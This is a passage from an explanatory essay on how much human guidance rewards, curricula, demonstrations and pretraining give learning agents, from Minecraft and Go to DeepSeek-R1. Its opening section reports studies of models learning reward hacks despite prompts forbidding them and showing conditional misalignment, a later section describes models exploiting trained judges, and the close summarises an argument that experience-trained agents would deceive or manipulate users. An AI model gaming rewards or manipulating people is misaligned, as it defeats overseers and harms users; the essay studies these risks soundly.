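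For these learners, the meaning of a reward seems to depend on the prompt. Rewarding a model for cheating also rewards it for doing as the prompt suggests if the prompt permits cheating, and for breaking the rules if the prompt forbids it. But a reward can outweigh an instruction. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated Anthropic's experiment with four openly available models. In one version, the prompt described the possible hacks and explicitly asked the models not to use them. All four still learned to use them under most training settings.

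Golechha and colleagues also found that the hacking appeared much more consistently than it spread to other behaviour. In the worst runs of that version, the models misbehaved in about 4 to 6% of cases, averaged over the tests. Anthropic's result may therefore depend on the model and on how its developers train it.

It is also unclear whether the models respond to the meaning of the added words or only to their form. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples of bad behaviour with inoculation prompts. The models passed the standard tests, but misbehaved again when a prompt resembled the one from training, even if it had the opposite meaning. The problem shrank but remained when the examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, which repeats seven earlier set-ups,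 also suggests in its title that a model may seem to have lost the bad behaviour because it has tied that behaviour to a prompt that the test leaves out.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The meaning of a prompt affects what the model does when it first reads the prompt, which would explain why irrelevant additions had so little effect in Wichers and colleagues' experiments. Training then links the behaviour to features of the prompt, including superficial ones, which would explain why a prompt with the opposite meaning can bring the behaviour back.

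During training, a language model reads a prompt and writes an answer. The training algorithm then uses the reward to adjust the network, usually without showing the model the number. So even a language model doesn't normally read its reward as a message the way Alex might read the candy.

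## Human knowledge outside the reward function

An inoculation prompt can change what a language model learns without changing any of its rewards. Designers can also help other agents without changing the reward, so an agent with a very simple reward function may still have had a lot of human help. For example, the training method in *FlashRFCL* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, but it also relies on a set of demonstrations, each recording a whole sequence of situations and actions.

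The order of tasks can matter just as much. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) tested agents in a small Minecraft world, where they had to reach a target in one of four rooms with lava and walls between them. An agent trained only on this task made no progress. Another agent learned the task acceptably when the researchers started it in a single room and added rooms and obstacles in five steps.

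An agent's success also depends on what it can observe. *EviCraft* (2026) compares Minecraft agents that have to perceive resources for themselves with agents that can read the game's own data about their surroundings. Among the weaker models tested, agents relying on perception made an iron pickaxe in 82 to 92% of runs. They obtained a diamond in only 32 to 40% of all runs, compared with 76 to 94% when they could read the data. Giving one of these models twice as much time raised its diamond rate only from 32 to 46%.

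### Minecraft agents compared

An untrained agent trying to get a log of wood almost never keeps attacking long enough to break a block. Designers have dealt with this in several ways, none of which involves the reward. Dreamer's designers made blocks break faster. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) gave their agent a special action that keeps attacking for as long as its tool requires. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) left the game as it was and trained their agent to imitate people.

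To imitate people, the agent needed to know which keys they had pressed, which an ordinary video doesn't show. Baker and colleagues therefore recorded 1,962 hours of play by paid contractors, including their keystrokes and mouse movements, and trained a network to work out the actions from the video. It identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly. They then used it to label about 70,000 hours of online videos and trained the agent to predict the players' next actions, which is a form of instructive feedback. This training alone produced a weak player, which made 0.19 crafting tables an hour compared with the contractors' 5.44. After further training with staged rewards for items, the agent could make diamond tools, a task that Baker and colleagues consider impossible to learn from scratch by reinforcement learning with these controls. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that the videos also gave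 the agent useful habits that the rewards didn't encourage, such as taking its crafting table with it to use again.

Kanitscheider's agent used no recordings of people. It had to fetch whichever of 107 items the program named, and earned +1 for the right one. When the program chose items at random, the agent learned to get only 17, counting an item as learned if the agent got it at least 5% of the time. A bonus for any item it had not yet held in the episode raised this to 43, and limiting the bonus to items it had not mastered raised it to about 70. Kanitscheider and colleagues then changed only how the program chose items, so that it mostly named those for which the agent's success rate was changing fastest, and the agent learned 82. They show only one run of each version, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, but they report little variation between runs.

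*Voyager* (2023) uses no rewards. It has GPT-4 propose tasks, write a program for each one and store the programs that work. These programs use Mineflayer, a library of ready-made commands for controlling a Minecraft player. According to *VoyagerVision* (2025), the prompt for choosing tasks focuses on collecting resources "from wooden to diamond". Voyager's designers therefore put a rough version of the milestone list into a prompt.

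Dreamer 4, the agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, had a much more detailed list. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play and practised inside its world model, never in the real game. In tests, its designers guided it to the diamond with a fixed sequence of 25 tasks. The sequence begins with 10 logs and 20 planks, and later includes 3 pieces of iron ore and 8 cobblestones. The original Dreamer had to find out for itself how many of each item it needed.

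The tests also give a rough idea of how much the sequence helped. Among versions that only imitated the recordings, one without task prompts made an iron pickaxe in 0.1% of episodes, and one with prompts did so in 16.9%. Reinforcement learning inside the world model raised that rate to 29% and the rate for diamonds from zero to 0.7%. The prompts therefore added more percentage points to the iron pickaxe rate than the rewards did. Some of the gain from prompts probably came from training, where the task labels would have helped the network distinguish recordings of different activities.

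In an October 2026 experiment, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu gave four copies of a general-purpose coding agent a one-paragraph objective, to defeat the Ender Dragon, the final enemy in Minecraft (*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, 2026). The experiment used no game rewards and no list of stages, and the agents wrote their own programs for Mineflayer. They had diamonds within two hours and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having written 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

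The instructions contained no strategy for the game, but ten minutes into the run, one agent proposed a division of labour. Soon one was looking for food and flint, another was going down for diamonds, and a third was preparing a portal to the Nether, an underworld that players must visit before they can reach the dragon. Ten minutes of play couldn't have taught them that they would need a portal. They must have known it from Gemini's earlier training, most likely from what people had written about Minecraft. They still had things to work out. The dragon killed them 69 times, and it took about 21 hours for one agent to point out that ten crystals kept restoring the dragon's health and find a way to reach them by stacking dirt.

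| Agent | Reward in the game | Other human help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanitscheider's agent (2021) | +1 for the requested item, plus a bonus for new ones | Choice of 107 items; one-button crafting, with impossible choices removed; a long-attack action; a rule for ordering tasks | Learned 82 of 107 items |
| VPT (2022) | Staged, for items on the way to diamond tools | 70,000 hours of video and 1,962 hours of labelled play | Made diamond tools |
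| Voyager (2023) | None | GPT-4, ready-made commands, a prompt about which resources to collect | Got as far as diamond tools |
| Dreamer (2023) | +1 for each of twelve items | One-button crafting, faster block breaking | Found a diamond in every run, but in only 0.4% of episodes at the end |
| Dreamer 4 (2025) | 1 for completing a task, with 20 kinds of task | 2,541 hours of recorded play, a sequence of 25 tasks | Found a diamond in 0.7% of episodes |
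| Gemini 4 Argon team (2026) | None | A pretrained model, ready-made commands, access to game data | Defeated the Ender Dragon |

The results aren't directly comparable. Dreamer 4, for instance, had twice as long per episode as Dreamer but had to craft with a mouse. The human help each agent received is easier to compare, but judging it by the reward column alone would get the comparison almost backwards. The two agents without game rewards relied on language models trained on enormous amounts of human writing. Dreamer's twelve rewards contain some knowledge of Minecraft, but Dreamer and Kanitscheider's agent are the only two in the table that learned without recordings or text from people.

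Dreamer's lack of an adaptive curriculum is weak evidence that it had little human help. Kanitscheider's adaptive curriculum orders tasks using only the agent's own success rates, so the rule contains no facts about Minecraft. A person needs to know less about the game to write that rule than to choose Dreamer's twelve items. However, Kanitscheider's team did supply knowledge of the game in other ways, for instance by removing crafting actions whenever the agent lacked the ingredients.

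### Go "without human knowledge"

In 2017 DeepMind made a stronger claim about AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced the program as a significant step towards a long-standing ambition to reach superhuman performance "with no human input". The scientific paper, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, is titled *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

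AlphaGo Zero received +1 for winning a game and −1 for losing, and nothing for capturing stones or holding territory. It learned by playing against itself. A neural network estimated how promising each move was and which side would win. Before each move, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search used these estimates to explore 1,600 possible continuations, which usually led to a better move than the network's first guess. Training then adjusted the network's estimates to match the search results and the game's actual winner.

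AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, and after three days and 4.9 million games it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It rediscovered many standard sequences of moves and eventually chose some previously unknown ones over them. Human beginners learn about "ladders", a type of long capturing sequence, almost at once, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

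Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objected that AlphaGo Zero was far from a blank slate. Its programmers, many of whom knew Go well, had built in the rules, the tree search and a type of network that recognises the same pattern anywhere on the board. They had also built in the board's symmetries, so the program could treat a position and its mirror image as equivalent. None of this came from reinforcement learning. DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games had no built-in rules or tree search, and Marcus suspected it would have failed at Go. He concluded that AlphaGo Zero demonstrates "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

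The paper supports him on how much the search matters. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 with its search and 3,055 when it played the move its network rated highest. But even without the search, its score was close to the 3,144 of the program that had beaten the European champion in 2015. The network had learned a lot about which moves are good, though it had done so with the help of the search.

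A defender can answer that nothing on Marcus's list is strategy. Someone who has just read the rules of Go still plays badly. The symmetries follow from the rules, and the search procedure compares possible sequences of moves but contains no judgments about which positions are good. Silver and colleagues also list the knowledge they used, and note that the program could play every legal move, including a kind of self-destructive move that all earlier programs had excluded. When they trained the same type of network on expert games instead, it predicted human moves better but played worse. The next program, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and shogi without using the symmetries. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) concedes, however, that Go suits this type of network particularly well because its rules are the same all over the board.

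Marcus is right that the paper's title is too broad, even though the program was given no human strategy, as the defence points out. The body of the paper says only that the program had "no knowledge of the domain beyond basic rules". That is nearly accurate, though the choice of search and network also reflected decades of experience with game-playing programs.

AlphaGo Zero could learn from a terminal reward largely because it played against itself. In the combination lock, nearly every attempt ended with the same reward of 0. In a game against an equal opponent, one side always wins, even if both play at random, so every result provides up to one bit of information. The opponent improved along with the program, which kept the games close. Dreamer had no such opponent, and it also had to learn the rules of its game from experience. Its designers gave it a list of intermediate stages, which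 AlphaGo Zero did not have.

### Agents rewarded only for surprise

Some agents learn without any reward for the task. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments, most of them video games, and rewarded them only for surprise. While the agent plays, a network tries to predict what it will observe next. The reward for a step is the squared error of the prediction,

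r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²,

where f(x, a) is the prediction from the current observation x and the action a, and φ(x′) is a compressed version of what the agent then observes. In the corridor, opening the first door would bring a reward because the agent had never seen what lay behind it. The reward would shrink as the view became familiar, and only a new door could then surprise the agent. Curiosity can therefore do much of the work of milestone rewards without anyone having to list the milestones.

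Burda and colleagues used the games' scores only to evaluate the agents. Curious agents scored better than random play in 70 or 75% of the 48 Atari games, depending on how the program compressed its observations. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered eleven levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies grew so long that the game software malfunctioned.

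Burda's team removed another source of help by hiding the end of each episode from their agents. Game programs normally signal when an episode has ended, and in many games this signal carries a good deal of information about the score. In Breakout, where the player has to keep a ball in the air, an agent can score well just by trying to stay alive. With the signal hidden, dying only took the agent back to the start. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because the start of the game had become boring.

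Random play is a low standard, and in games such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey some curious agents did worse than that. Curiosity can also distract an agent from its goal. In a maze of nine rooms, an agent rewarded only at the goal never found it, while agents that were also curious usually learned to reach it every time. But learning slowed drastically when the researchers added a television that changed channels at random whenever the agent pressed a button. The agent could never predict the next channel, so it kept getting rewarded for watching.

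Burda and colleagues raise the main objection to their own results, that game designers are "very good at setting up curriculums". Designers put new scenery and enemies further along in a game to keep people playing, so an agent that looks for new things will tend to make progress. On this view, the human guidance was in the game rather than the reward.

This is probably true of Mario, and it makes "learned without any human guidance" too strong a description. It seems less true of the simulated four-legged robot in the same study, which developed something like walking on a track with no levels or secret rooms. The objection also applies to human players and to any other agent that plays Mario, whatever its reward. Mario's designers arranged the levels for everyone, but Hafner's group chose or adopted twelve rewards for Dreamer, so only the rewards support the complaint that Dreamer's designers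 told it what to do.

Minecraft would be a harder test for curiosity than Mario. Its worlds are practically endless, so an agent could keep finding new landscapes without ever digging for iron. Kanitscheider's team avoided this problem with a bonus that counts only new items, but somebody first had to decide that items matter more than landscapes.

### Rewards that evolution selected

The Hacker News commenter wongarsu defended the description of Dreamer by pointing out that people who learn Minecraft get rewarded for the same steps. But people, like Dreamer, don't choose what they find rewarding. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) treat basic rewards, such as the pleasure of eating, as a product of evolution and simulate how selection might produce them.

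They distinguish an agent's reward from its *fitness*, which measures how well the agent did over its whole life by the standard used for selection. The agent learns from its rewards and never receives its fitness. The best reward function is the one that gives agents the highest average fitness across many environments, and it need not reward the same things that fitness measures.

In the first simulation by Singh's team, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gains one point of fitness each time it eats. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. (Booth and colleagues later asked people to write reward functions for this kind of world, and about half got them wrong.) Singh's team had a computer test 3,240 reward functions. With each, Q-learning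 agents lived for 75,000 steps in worlds with food and water in different corners.

Many of these reward functions led to higher fitness than any that considered only hunger. The best gave a hungry agent −0.05 per step when it was also thirsty and −0.01 when it wasn't, so drinking raised its reward by 0.04 per step. When this difference was too large, agents kept themselves from being thirsty but ate too little.

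In the second simulation, an agent had to open a box and eat the food inside immediately, before it escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first half of an agent's life. The best reward function made opening boxes slightly rewarding in itself. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, so they were ready to eat as soon as food appeared.

The agents inherited a preference for drinking or opening boxes, which is useful in every world of that kind, but they had to learn where the water or the boxes were. Singh and colleagues describe these as two levels of adaptation, in which the reward adapts to all the environments and each agent adapts to its own. Dreamer's rewards are similar, because an iron pickaxe is useful in every Minecraft world but the agent has to find the iron.

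The researchers wrote a measure of fitness that counted only food, and the value of water emerged from the search, so it would be odd to say that someone had told these agents to drink. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), no program ranks the agents by fitness. Each agent inherits its reward function from a parent, and its age and energy determine whether it reproduces or dies. A reward for an intermediate step therefore does not always reflect something a person chose to teach.

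An inherited reward still gives the agent information. An agent that finds water rewarding has a head start over one that has to discover the connection between drinking and eating, and it would have the same head start if a programmer had written the reward. The knowledge came from trial and error in both generations of learning, but the individual agent did only part of that trial and error. How much an agent has left to discover depends only on what its reward contains, though we need to know where the reward came from to say whether anyone told the agent something.

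Evolution can't have given people a reward for making furnaces or iron pickaxes in Minecraft, because skill at the game didn't help our ancestors reproduce. People inherit more general rewards, such as curiosity and perhaps a liking for tools that work. They enjoy making an iron pickaxe because they already want to make progress in the game, or because a friend or a guide has told them what it is for. In that respect, a human beginner is closer to Burda's curious agents, with a great deal of advice added, than to Dreamer. Dreamer's rewards were much more specific to the task than any a person is born with, although wongarsu is right that people also learn from rewards they didn't choose.

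## Language models rewarded for answers, steps and rubrics

Three months before the argument over Dreamer, the Chinese company DeepSeek made much the same claim about a language model. Its researchers used rewards to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero to solve hard mathematics problems, and gave it no worked solutions during this training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper, which later appeared in Nature, says that they did not explicitly teach the model how to solve problems: "we simply provide it with the right incentives". Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reported that DeepSeek's models learned "without explicitly being told how to get to the solution". Hafner had said "exactly" rather than "explicitly".

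DeepSeek's claim is easier to defend than Hafner's in one respect, because DeepSeek's reward contained no list of stages. But R1-Zero had already learned from an enormous amount of text before its first reward, while Dreamer started untrained.

### How one reward trains a whole answer

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. For R1-Zero, an episode was one answer to one question, and each token was an action. An answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later in training up to twice that. The policy started as a *base model*, a network that has only learned to predict text.

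At each training step, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A simple program compared each final answer with the known solution, or ran the model's code on test cases, and rewarded the correct ones. A format reward of equal weight went to answers that kept the reasoning between two tags. The algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), then compared each answer with the others to the same question:

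A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose all 16 answers have the right format and four are correct. The format reward cancels out because every answer gets it. Each correct answer gets an advantage A of 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. The algorithm makes every token in a correct answer more likely, including any useless or mistaken ones, and every token in a wrong answer less likely.

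If all 16 answers are wrong, A is zero for each and the model learns nothing about mathematics from the question. A reward for the final answer therefore works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. If the model gets a question right 15.6% of the time, 93% of groups contain at least one correct answer. If it got a question right once in a million attempts, only about one group in 62,500 would contain one, much like the combination lock with a terminal reward.

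Before this training, the model averaged 15.6% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition. After 10,400 steps and about 5.3 million answers, it scored 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised this to 86.7%. The answers also grew longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. In one passage, which DeepSeek's researchers call an "aha moment", the model interrupts itself to reconsider an equation.

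The researchers' prompt asked the model to reason before answering, and the format reward enforced this layout, but they avoided advising it on what the reasoning should contain. DeepSeek-R1, the model they released for general use, had more help, including thousands of example conversations. They also rewarded it for keeping its reasoning in one language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. This reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the scores.

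### Three ways to mark a solution

Designers can reward more than the final answer. A *step reward* scores each line of the reasoning. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, often with points attached, and a second language model usually applies it.

A solution printed by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, shows how differently these rewards can treat the same work. The question concerns 900 people who all own a bag of sweets. Of these, 195 also own a ring, 367 own golf clubs and 562 own a spade. Exactly 437 people own two of the four things and 234 own three. How many own all four? A base model called X the number it was looking for and, after some false starts, finished like this:

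1. 900 = (195 + 367 + 562 + 900) − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3X
2. 900 = 1,924 − 805 − 3X
3. 900 = 1,119 − 3X
4. X = 73

The first line and the answer are both right. The first line starts from all the possessions and subtracts everyone's second, third and fourth items, which leaves one item per person. In the second line, the total should be 2,024 and the number subtracted should be 905. The model's figures are both 100 too low, so the mistakes cancel. Yue and colleagues present the solution as correct, which suggests that a reader who knows the answer can easily miss a faulty step.

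A second solution has no mistakes and starts by working out how many people own only one thing. A rubric might give 4 points for the answer 73, 2 for the total of 2,024, 3 for subtracting the extra items and 1 for saying what X stands for.

| Reward | Base model's solution | Faultless solution by another route |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 1 | 1 |
| Share of correct steps | 0.75 | 1 |
| Rubric, out of 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

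The final-answer reward doesn't depend on the method used. A step reward requires a judge with enough knowledge to recognise a valid step, which is a lot, but it doesn't favour a particular method because any valid route earns it. This rubric favours one method by giving 3 points for subtracting the extra items. Those points work like Dreamer's +1 for a furnace, except that a furnace is necessary for getting a diamond, while the items can be counted without this subtraction. A better rubric would accept any sound way of counting, and would then contain less of the method.

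Researchers compared rewards for answers with rewards for steps before reasoning models became common. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two kinds of feedback led to similar numbers of correct answers to school word problems, but that feedback on answers alone led to more faulty reasoning behind those correct answers. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgments of single steps. A checker trained on these judgments was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on final answers. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) cites both studies for the point that a reward for the outcome can hide invalid reasoning.

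DeepSeek's researchers nevertheless decided against using a trained judge of steps or answers for R1-Zero, because they had seen models exploit such judges. Gupta and Joshi (2026) collect examples in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. In one, rephrasing a model's answers erased 43% of the reward it had gained by training against a judge of reasoning steps. In another, 94% of a model's outputs shrank to the words "Thought Process:", which the judge happened to approve. Simple checkers tend instead to reject correct answers, such as 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2.

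Rubrics are mainly for tasks without one checkable answer, such as medical advice or open-ended writing. Gupta and Joshi note that a rubric can fail because the judge applies a criterion wrongly or because the criterion itself is wrong. A designer who puts more of the method into a reward also has more chances to make a mistake.

A designer can encourage correct intermediate steps by building them into the question instead of rewarding them. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first, and rewards only the last answer. After training on such pairs, a model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) solved 69% of chains of three problems, compared with 40% after ordinary training.

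### Rewards decided by a coin toss

If a reward teaches a model mathematics, making the reward meaningless should stop the learning. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had prepared for mathematics. It started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. They trained it five times, with a different reward each time:

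| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model itself had given most often before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about mathematics, yet training on them produced nearly three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. The training must have drawn on something already in the model.

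Shao and colleagues identified part of the explanation. Before training, the model wrote about 65% of its solutions as computer code, although it couldn't run the code. These solutions were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. After training with any of the meaningless rewards, about 90% or more of the solutions contained code. But using code more often can't explain the whole improvement. If the model had used code every time without getting better at it, its score would have risen to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points rather than 21.4.

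They trace the change to GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a token's probability, for example to 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.1 reaches this limit at 0.12, but one at 0.9 never reaches it, because the limit would be 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1. With random rewards, this favours whatever the model already tends to write. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also finds no information in such rewards, and describes the updates as mostly changing how varied the answers are.

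The result does not hold for language models in general. Models from Meta's Llama family and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo family barely improved or got worse with meaningless rewards. Even the Qwen model did much less well on the 2025 AIME, whose questions postdate its training data. Rewards other than the correct answer changed its score on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Some of the gain may also reflect a poor starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same group, reports that adding irrelevant text to the prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that a training method should at least beat a better prompt, which requires no training.

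The Qwen models may also have seen the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained a Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorised. Its performance improved steadily with correct rewards, improved little or not at all with random rewards, and collapsed when wrong answers were rewarded. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly suggests that meaningless rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

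Memory can't explain all the gains from random rewards, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, got large gains on newly generated problems. They used copies of an OLMo model saved at different points in its original training. Early copies learned little even from correct rewards. Later ones learned from correct rewards but hardly from random ones. Some copies saved after the developers began adding selected, task-focused texts to the training data improved a lot with random rewards as well.

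Mao and colleagues trained two neighbouring copies on identical answers with identical coin tosses, to rule out differences in which answers happened to earn rewards. The later copy gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. With another set of answers, the later copy's best run rose from 13.5% to 80%, but its average gain was only 4.5 points. The best runs are weak evidence because picking the best of 16 coin-toss runs by test score uses the right answers to choose the run.

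The words in the prompt also mattered. In one experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no run got above 23%. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so the instruction must have drawn out something the model had learned earlier.

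### What the base model can do in 256 attempts

Yue and colleagues looked for prior knowledge more directly, by giving base models many attempts. Their measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The figures below are for a Qwen model on competition problems that it had not trained on, with correct answers as the reward:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
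|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the chance of solving a problem at the first attempt, but slightly reduced the number of problems solved at least once over repeated attempts. The pattern was similar for other models and for programming. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a smaller Qwen model had got right only after training, and found that the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

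Some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts per problem, and an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so that many blind guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. They therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 school problems they checked and five of the six AIME problems. The solution with the cancelling mistakes suggests that such checks are somewhat lenient, but the programming results support the same conclusion, because code that passes every test is very hard to guess.

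Even the "aha moment" has a precedent in the base model, which nobody had yet rewarded for checking anything. Earlier in the solution about the 900 people, the model got a negative number of residents, wrote that this was impossible, and started again.

However, whether a solution is "already in the base model" is a matter of degree. As Yue and colleagues admit, a program that picked tokens at random would also find every solution eventually. If a base model finds a solution once in 256 attempts, someone still has to supply 8 bits of information to pick it out, and a user who doesn't know the answer can't do that. The reward supplies this information during training, so the model needs fewer attempts afterwards. That is a real improvement, though a smaller achievement than inventing the solution.

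Yue and colleagues found that *distillation*, in which a model learns to reproduce the written solutions of a stronger one, did extend what a model could solve. This is instructive feedback, since the solutions give the right token at every point.

### New procedures from old steps

Other researchers have found abilities that the base model almost certainly lacked. Abdulsalam and colleagues invented a language with rules for replacing strings of letters, so that they knew everything their model had seen. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another might turn "bc" into "a". The model first learned to apply one rule at a time. It then earned a reward only for reducing a long string to the right letter in the right format. The model couldn't solve the hardest problems within the permitted length if it applied the rules one at a time.

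The base model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After training, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules and turn "bae" straight into "a", a step that appeared nowhere in its earlier training. A second model, which only imitated its own successful answers, learned many invalid shortcuts because it copied every step in those answers, including the invalid ones. GRPO also lowers the probability of steps that are common in failed answers, which probably explains the difference.

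Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report a similar effect. Their model could already transform a string of letters in several ways. After it was rewarded for applying two transformations in a row, it could also apply longer sequences. Training it to predict text from the same data did not produce this ability, and neither did rewards for tasks that didn't require combining transformations. In their post about the work, they argue that pessimistic results like Yue and colleagues' hold only for tasks that the base model can already do fairly well.

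But combining known steps has limits. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught models to solve equations by working forwards, backwards or both. When rewarded for correct answers, models that had learned both strategies reached at least 95% accuracy because they learned which one suited each problem. Models that had learned only one strategy stopped at about 50 or 60% and never came up with the other. *OMEGA* (2025) found accuracy close to zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

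These findings are compatible. A reward for the final answer can lead a model to combine steps it already takes into a new procedure, but in these experiments it rarely led to an approach that wasn't built from such steps. The experiments all used fairly small models, and the run in the table above lasted 450 training steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400, so they are a poor guide to what the largest models can discover with much longer training.

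### Which parts of the Minecraft argument still apply

The commenter 827a complained that Dreamer's designers had rewarded the necessary steps. That complaint applies to a rubric that lists the stages of one particular solution, but not to R1-Zero, whose reward for a correct answer contained even less of the method than Dreamer's twelve milestones did.

Hafner's defence of Dreamer doesn't extend to a pretrained model. He could argue that Dreamer had to find by playing whatever its designers had left out of its rewards and controls, because it started with no knowledge of the game. People never rewarded R1-Zero for a step of algebra, but its base model had already learned to predict text in which people had written down a great many such steps. Predicting the next word of somebody's solution is learning from instructive feedback. In this respect R1-Zero is more like the Minecraft agent that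 imitated 70,000 hours of video before it received any rewards than like Dreamer.

Random rewards can help show whether training taught a model a new method or strengthened one it already had. They could hardly have taught Dreamer to find diamonds, because it had no useful habits to strengthen. When random rewards raise a language model's score, the model largely had the method before training. Judging what a model discovered from its rewards therefore requires knowing what it could do without them, and the reward function doesn't contain that information.

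### Learning without human data

Some researchers want to remove human examples from the training tasks as well. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a language model set its own programming puzzles. The model writes a short program and an input, and running the program gives the output. The model then has to work out one of these three from the other two. It earns one reward for solving a puzzle and another for setting a puzzle that it solves sometimes but not always.

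The researchers supplied no collection of problems or answers, and their best model did slightly better on average than similar ones trained on tens of thousands of selected examples. "Zero data" fairly describes that stage of training, but people chose the three kinds of puzzle and the programming language, and the model had already learned from human text and code. Most of the experiments also used Qwen2.5 models, a family in which random rewards can work surprisingly well. Like Kanitscheider's rule for ordering Minecraft tasks, the reward for puzzles of the right difficulty arranges a curriculum without containing any facts about the subject.

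Yue and colleagues suggest several ways that training with rewards might take a model beyond its base model's abilities, including longer training, better exploration and repeated exchanges with an environment. For the last, they cite *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the textbook. Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn mostly from their own experience, because human data can't take them much beyond what people already know. The rewards would come from measurable effects in the world. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, and the user's feedback could adjust the combination.

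Such a reward leaves the method almost entirely to the agent. Steven Byrnes, a researcher in AI safety, replied within weeks that this makes it dangerous. He accepts that agents could become very capable this way, but argues that they would come to care about the measurements and the user's approval, and would deceive or manipulate people when that brought more reward than helping them. Letting users correct the reward doesn't solve this, because the agent could gain by influencing the corrections. Byrnes regards choosing a reward that would produce good motives as an unsolved technical problem.

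Byrnes fears that designers will tell their agents too little about what people want, which is nearly the reverse of 827a's objection that Dreamer's designers had told their agent too much for its discoveries to deserve credit. Unlike a heart-rate monitor, human text gives a model many methods, which the model then can't be said to have discovered, and a great deal of information about which methods people find acceptable.
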